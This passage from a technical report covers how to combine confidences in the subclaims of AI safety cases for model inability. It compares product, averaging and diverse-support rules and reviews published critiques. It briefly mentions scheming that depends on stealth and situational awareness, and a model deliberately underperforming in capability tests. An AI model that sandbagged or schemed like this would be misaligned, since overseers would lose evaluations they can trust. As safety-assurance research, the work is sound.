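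### When assessors know the number they need

Dividing the target can also bias the estimates, because an assessor who knows that a subclaim needs 98.6% may report 98.6%. Few people can tell 97% confidence from 99%, but the product of five subclaims is 86% if each is at 97% and 95% if each is at 99%. An assessor could therefore turn a clear failure into a pass by making small adjustments in good faith.

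Barrett and colleagues describe the underlying psychology as motivated reasoning. People reason differently when they want a particular answer than when they want an accurate one, and a developer writing a safety case for its own model clearly wants a particular one. None of this research tests whether assessors move their estimates towards a subclaim's target when they know it, so the size of any effect is unknown. Reported confidences that all fall just above their targets would be a reason for suspicion.

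The simplest remedy is to collect confidence estimates before anyone calculates the shares. This fits the planning methods, since both Albert's method and the square-root rule start from present confidence levels. To counter a different bias, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* similarly recommends that reviewers decide which parts of a safety case are weakest before they see the developer's own assessment, and that team members judge separately before discussing.

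Even if the shares are hidden, an assessor who knows the overall target and the number of subclaims can work out an equal share. To prevent this, the decision-maker could also hide the target, or assign each subclaim to someone who doesn't know how many others there are.

Secrecy also stops working once testing begins, because others can infer from the test plan how much confidence the developer hopes to gain. At that point the assessors can commit to their likelihoods before seeing results. For the second elicitation team, they would record that it would find a missed capability three times in four, so a clean result would raise C from 0.88 to 0.967. After the test, nobody could claim 0.986 without explaining what had changed. An outsider can also check the three-in-four figure on reference models, which is much harder to do for a bare statement of confidence.

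Preregistration would put these commitments on record. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that national AI safety institutes keep secure registries and review the methods before researchers collect data. Kaur wants developers to register the harm categories, the rates they aim to detect and their decision criteria, and to report both elicitation rates with every clean result. In a preliminary look at nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials, and none with the information needed to correct for correlation.

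## What changes when subclaims do not combine as a simple conjunction?

If an argument needs all three of its subclaims, an assessor must be about 98.3% sure of each to be 95% sure of the conclusion. If the three are independent grounds for the conclusion and any one would be enough, the assessor needs to be only about 63% sure of each. The structure of an argument can therefore matter more than the exact confidences, and a developer who uses the wrong rule to combine them may report far more confidence than the evidence supports.

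In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product rule and the sum of doubts for general use and set out alternatives. They distinguish steps in an argument by how the subclaims relate to the parent claim above them. Diverse subclaims support the parent in different ways. Partitioned subclaims each cover a separate part of the possibilities. A contained subclaim adds nothing to a stronger one. Cumulative subclaims build on each other, and the parent depends on all of them.

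The table applies each rule to their example of three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The last column gives the confidence that each of three equal subclaims would need under that rule to reach a target of 95%.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 | 98.33% |
| Product | Product of the confidences | 0.612 | 98.30% |
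| Cumulative | Product, each confidence given the earlier subclaims | 0.761 | 98.30% |
| Partitioned | Average, weighted by the size of each part | 0.85 with equal weights | 95% |
| Contained | The highest confidence | 0.90 | 95% in the strongest |
| Diverse | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 | 63.2% |

The detect, revise and take-offline chain is cumulative, so the product is exact there. The argument from A to E is also cumulative, and splitting its doubt budget equally still requires about 99% confidence in each subclaim. The more generous rules can help only within a single subclaim or if the developer adds a second argument.

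### Diverse support

Suppose engineers claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run. Testing makes them 95% confident of this, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, makes them 90% confident. Bloomfield and Rushby treat each method as eliminating some of the reasons for doubt. Testing leaves 5% doubt, and if the two methods fail independently, static analysis removes nine-tenths of it. The remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5%.

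For n equal subclaims, the doubt allowed about each is the n-th root of the doubt budget. With three subclaims and a budget of 0.05, that is 0.368, so each needs 63.2% confidence, as shown in the table. With two, each needs 77.6%.

These low figures depend on the subclaims being independent. Bloomfield and Rushby note that two subclaims at 49% combine to 74% if they are independent, but the combined figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they eliminate the same doubts, to 98%, if they eliminate entirely different ones. They see little other use for the lower end, the contained case, but it gives a safe minimum when nobody can defend independence. A developer who relies on it needs at least one subclaim at 95%, and the other subclaims do not raise the combined confidence.

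The 63% figure is correct if each subclaim, when true, would establish the parent by itself, so that the argument fails only when all three are false. It is wrong if each figure is an assessor's confidence in the parent after seeing one piece of evidence, because each figure then already includes the assessor's starting confidence. For example, if an assessor starts at 50% and would reach 63.2% after any one of three independent tests, each test multiplies the odds by about 1.7. All three together multiply the odds by about 5, which brings the assessor to 83%. To reach 95%, each test alone would have to bring the assessor to 72.7%.

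In the earlier calculation, a clean result from one elicitation team raised confidence from 70% to 92.1%, and a clean result from a second, independent team raised it to 98.3%. Either result alone would leave 7.9% doubt, and multiplying the two doubts would wrongly give 99.4% confidence. That leaves 0.6% doubt, about a third of the correct 1.7%.

Subclaims at 63% are also hard to use in practice, because Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only after reviewers have accepted every subclaim as true, and a reviewer is unlikely to accept one with a 37% chance of being false. Diverse support is therefore better suited to raising confidence from 90% to 99% than to reaching 95% from weak subclaims.

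Some inability arguments need only one of their subclaims to be true. Google DeepMind treated both stealth and situational awareness as necessary for severe harm from scheming, so a model that lacks either is safe in that respect. An assessor who is 80% sure that a model lacks each ability would be 96% sure that it lacks at least one, if the two were independent. But models that are more capable in general tend to be better at both, so the right figure is probably lower. It would be 80% if a model always had both abilities or neither.

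### A doubtful sideclaim limits every rule

Bloomfield and Rushby multiply each rule's result by confidence in the sideclaim. The rule's result is at most 1, so confidence in the parent can't exceed confidence in the sideclaim. If confidence in the sideclaim is 94%, confidence in the parent is 94% even when all three subclaims are certain. The next table gives the confidence that each of three equal subclaims needs for a 95% target.

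| Confidence in the sideclaim | Conjunction (product) | Average | Independent diverse support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.99 | 98.6% | 96.0% | 65.7% |
| 0.97 | 99.3% | 97.9% | 72.6% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Below 0.95 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

In the software example, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 90% confidence in the sideclaim that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent. Multiplying 99.5% by 90% gives 89.55%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone, even though extra evidence that favours a claim shouldn't lower confidence in it.

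The multiplication is wrong here because it treats the argument as worthless if the two methods overlap, when the engineers would still have 95% confidence from testing. Including that case gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99.1%. If the strongest support still holds when a sideclaim fails, the assessor should fall back on that support instead of multiplying by the confidence in the sideclaim.

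Other sideclaims, if false, undermine every line of support at once. For example, B is the claim that the proxy tasks represent real attacks. If three elicitation teams all work on the same proxy tasks and B is false, none of the teams has shown anything about real attacks. If confidence in B is 92%, adding more teams can't raise confidence in the conclusion to 95%.

### When averaging is the right rule

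The rule for partitioned subclaims comes from the law of total probability. If exactly one of several cases will occur, the chance that the parent is true is

w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

where wᵢ is the weight of case i, its share of the total concern, and cᵢ is confidence that the parent holds in that case. The weights add up to 1.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider a system with two hazards. Dividing the argument into two parts would leave out the case where both hazards occur together, so they add a third part for everything else. The three parts have weights of 60%, 30% and 10% and confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average confidence is 90.5%, and multiplying it by the 99% confidence in the sideclaim that the parts are separate and complete gives 89.6%.

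A weighted average lets a strong part make up for a weak one. If the third part stayed at 80%, the other two would need only about 96.7% each to bring the weighted average to 95%. In a conjunction, a single subclaim at 80% would rule out any target above 80%.

Suppose a developer claims that a model can't help with either of two types of attack, such as tricking employees into giving away passwords and sabotaging industrial equipment. The assessor is 90% confident about each, but the claim is true only if the model lacks both abilities. Out of 1,000 equally likely situations, the model has each ability in 100. If those situations are all different, it lacks both abilities in 800. If they coincide, it lacks both in 900, and if the abilities are independent, in 810. Confidence in the claim is therefore between 80% and 90%, and averaging the two confidences gives the top of that range, which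 is correct only if the situations coincide.

When two subclaims have unequal confidences, the average is higher than the confidence that both are true, even in the best case. Confidences of 95% and 85% average 90%, but confidence that both are true can't exceed 85%.

The two attack types don't partition the possibilities, because the same model can have both abilities. Averaging would be right for a different claim, that the next attack will not succeed, because the next attack belongs to one type or the other. Suppose half of all attacks are of each type, the two abilities are independent, and any attack of a type the model can help with succeeds. The chance that none of n attacks succeeds is

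0.81 + 0.18 × 0.5ⁿ

The model has neither ability with probability 0.81 and exactly one with probability 0.18. If it has one, every attack fails only if they all require the ability it lacks. The chance that every attack fails is therefore 0.90 for one attack, which equals the average. It falls to 0.855 for two attacks and 0.810 for ten, which equals the product. A model released to the public will face many attacks, so the developer should use a rule for conjunctions.

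Averaging is easy to misapply. In another example, Bloomfield and Rushby base the claim that a program is correct on three subclaims: it passed its tests (97%), its specification is correct (99%) and the test oracle, which decides whether each result is right, is correct (92%). They average these to 96%. But the subclaims do not cover separate cases, and a wrong oracle would undermine the test results. If the claim depends on all three, the argument supports at most 92% confidence, and multiplying them gives 88%.

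They acknowledge that the subclaims depend on each other in ways the average does not account for, and they recommend a Bayesian network for such steps. A Bayesian network is a diagram of the dependencies with a table of probabilities for each part, from which software calculates the remaining probabilities. With invented probabilities, their network gives 99.49% confidence in the program after it passes its tests.

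Most of that confidence comes from the starting assumptions. In the network, the probability that a program is correct is about 98.5% before any test. Correct programs pass 98.53% of the time and incorrect ones 33.07%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 3. An assessor who started at 50% would reach only 75% after a pass. A developer who uses such a network for an inability claim should report the confidence both before and after testing.

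### Counterexamples to published methods

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They tried to reproduce each method's worked example, then changed it to see whether the result stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve. Two of the other three had no example they could reproduce, and the third had an example unsuitable for this test.

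Graydon and Holloway gave a counterexample to a method by Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee, which scores each piece of evidence for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty, with the three scores adding up to 1. They imagined a system with 21 hazards, 20 of them ruled out by formal proof, each with a sufficiency of 0.80. The method averages over the hazards, so the whole argument gets a sufficiency of 0.801. When they supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises for one of the proofs and cut its sufficiency to 0.05, the overall score fell only to 0.765. In a third version, operating records showed one hazard occurring far more often than its limit allowed, and the score was still 0.777. By the method's own informal test, all three arguments would be acceptable.

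Their second objection is that the score depends on how the writer divides the hazards. They merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and reported that the score dropped from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure is wrong because they divided the sum of the three remaining sufficiencies (0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815 = 1.665) by the old count of 21 instead of by 3. The correct score is 0.555. That is still far too large a change for a difference in wording, but uncertainty would be only 0.075, so the method would probably not reject the argument, although they say it does.

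Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar example for their own averaging rule. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived because a natural partition leaves little room for arbitrary choices and confidence in a smaller piece would differ from confidence in the whole. For example, a test campaign split into ten parts would justify less confidence in each part.

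That reply works better for divided evidence than for divided hazards, since a narrower hazard is often easier to rule out. Correct weights solve the problem more directly. If the two original subclaims each had a weight of 0.5, the ten that replace the first should share its 0.5, which keeps the average at 72.5%. The developer then has to justify the weights. Graydon and Holloway observe that the published examples gave hazards equal weights, although some hazards lead to far worse accidents than others.

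Methods that multiply confidences have the opposite fault. One method by Cyra and Górski, applied to 20 hazards, gives "very low" confidence in safety even if the assessor is certain that four hazards are under control, has very high confidence about thirteen, and has high confidence about three. It gives the same grade if 19 hazards are certainly under control and there is almost no evidence about the last, so no pass mark could accept the first argument and reject the second. The low result in the first case may well be right for a conjunction of independent subclaims, but a reviewer also needs the separate confidences to see whether many small doubts or one large one caused it.

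Bloomfield and Rushby answer the example of a single weak subclaim with their soundness check. The check would catch a subclaim at 0.05, but not one at 0.80 that reviewers have accepted as true. With 19 subclaims at 0.99 and one at 0.80, the average is 0.98. If the argument needs all twenty, confidence can't exceed 0.80, and the product is 0.66. Anyone who uses the average should therefore check that the subclaims are separate cases.

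Bloomfield and Rushby have a stronger reply to Graydon and Holloway's example of a doubtful hazard list. In that example, confidence in the list's completeness falls to 0.1%, not 0.01% as Bloomfield and Rushby report. Completeness is a sideclaim in Assurance 2.0, so the calculation multiplies by the confidence in it. With 90% confidence in the subclaims, the result is 76.5% if confidence in completeness is 85%, and 0.09% if it is 0.1%.

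Neither reply shows that assessors using these rules reach accurate conclusions. Graydon and Holloway found only two empirical tests among the methods they reviewed. In one, 31 master's students judged simple arguments, and their answers differed from the method's results by about as much as from their own earlier answers. The other was a survey of 21 safety experts who had only watched a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, and eight were neutral. Bloomfield and Rushby defend their rules with derivations and invented examples.

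Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different people get similar results, whether acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether high scores go with fewer accidents. Developers could run the first two tests on inability arguments now. The third needs a record of failures, which doesn't yet exist for frontier AI.

### Why practitioners distrust the numbers

Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners that help explain why so few people use these methods. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) report in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that thirteen knew of quantitative methods but had never used one on a real system, and only two had used one. The practitioners averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, mostly in fields such as carmaking, defence and aviation. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts,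 so the proportions may not hold for the profession as a whole.

Some objected that nobody knows whether the methods work. One warned that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", since people tend to trust figures. Another expected trouble explaining to a regulator where a confidence of 86% came from. Ten had difficulty interpreting the results, such as deciding whether 0.82, or 0.87 after more work, is enough to release a system. A target derived from tolerable risk would show whether 0.82 is enough, but it would not resolve doubts about where that figure came from.

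Thirteen participants mentioned effort as another barrier. Diemert and colleagues point out that a real safety case can have about 500 elements, and that one Bayesian method needs two numbers for each, or about 1,000 in all. Bloomfield and Rushby's rules need fewer, mainly a confidence for each piece of evidence and sideclaim, and weights for each partition.

The participants relied mostly on other methods. All 19 used reviews, and 12 used defeaters. One described a safety case in which a search for defeaters turned up about 25 problems that earlier reviews had missed, about 12 of them hard to fix. This participant, the only one with a favourable view of quantitative methods, found that experts gave better estimates when they could react to a proposed starting value. A developer can search for defeaters first and then ask assessors to put numbers on the doubts that remain.

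### Options when the target is out of reach

A developer who can't raise the combined confidence in subclaims A through E to 95% can look for a second argument. The first argument leaves a doubt of 0.311. If the second is independent and would be sufficient by itself, it needs a confidence of about 84% to reduce that doubt to 0.05.

A truly independent second argument is hard to find. Suppose the developer runs a study in which people attempt realistic attacks with the model's help. The study avoids the doubts about proxy tasks, elicitation and scores (B, C and D), but still depends on having the right threat scenarios (A) and on nothing restoring the capability later (E). The overall confidence is then

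0.90 × 0.95 × [1 − 0.194 × (1 − s)]

where 0.194 is the combined doubt about B, C and D, and s is confidence in the study. With s at 0.90 the result is 83.8%, and even a perfect study gives only 85.5%. If the developer first raises A and E to 98.5% each, a study at about 89% is enough to reach 95%, with no further work on B, C and D. But if the model deliberately underperforms in the tests and the study alike, the two lines fail together.

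Barrett and colleagues describe another option, which is to make a weaker claim with more confidence. For example, instead of claiming that the model gives no attacker any useful help, a developer could claim that it gives none to non-experts.

| Situation | Probability | Yearly risk of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims are true | 0.70 | 0.0001 |
| Only the weaker claim is true | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
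| Neither is true | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The overall risk is about 0.0007 a year whichever claim the developer makes. But a cautious reviewer who sees only one claim and its confidence will assume the worst about everything else. For the stronger claim, that gives 0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.0031. For the weaker one, it gives 0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.01, or just under 0.001. If the limit is 0.001, the developer can justify the release with the weaker claim but not with the stronger one.

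A claim can also be too weak to be useful. If the risk were 0.001 even when the weaker claim was true, the reviewer would have to be certain of the claim to stay within the limit. Narrowing a claim also doesn't strengthen every subclaim. If the developer considers only lone non-experts and a few months of use, A might rise to 0.98 and E to 0.99, but with B, C and D unchanged, the product is still only 0.78. To raise confidence in C, the developer could claim only that the model falls short of a higher skill level, such as an experienced professional's. A low score would then leave more room for imperfect elicitation.

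Finally, the developer can stop claiming inability and treat the model as capable. In the earlier illustration, one capable model in twenty causes serious harm within a year, a risk of 0.05. The safeguards would have to prevent 98% of that harm to meet a limit of 0.001. If the decision-maker accepts the confidence of 0.689 from A to E as partial evidence, but assumes that the model is capable whenever the argument fails, the risk without safeguards is about 0.0156, and the safeguards would still have to prevent about 94% of the harm. The developer would have to test the safeguards on a model that has the capability, because users of a weaker model may never seriously challenge them.
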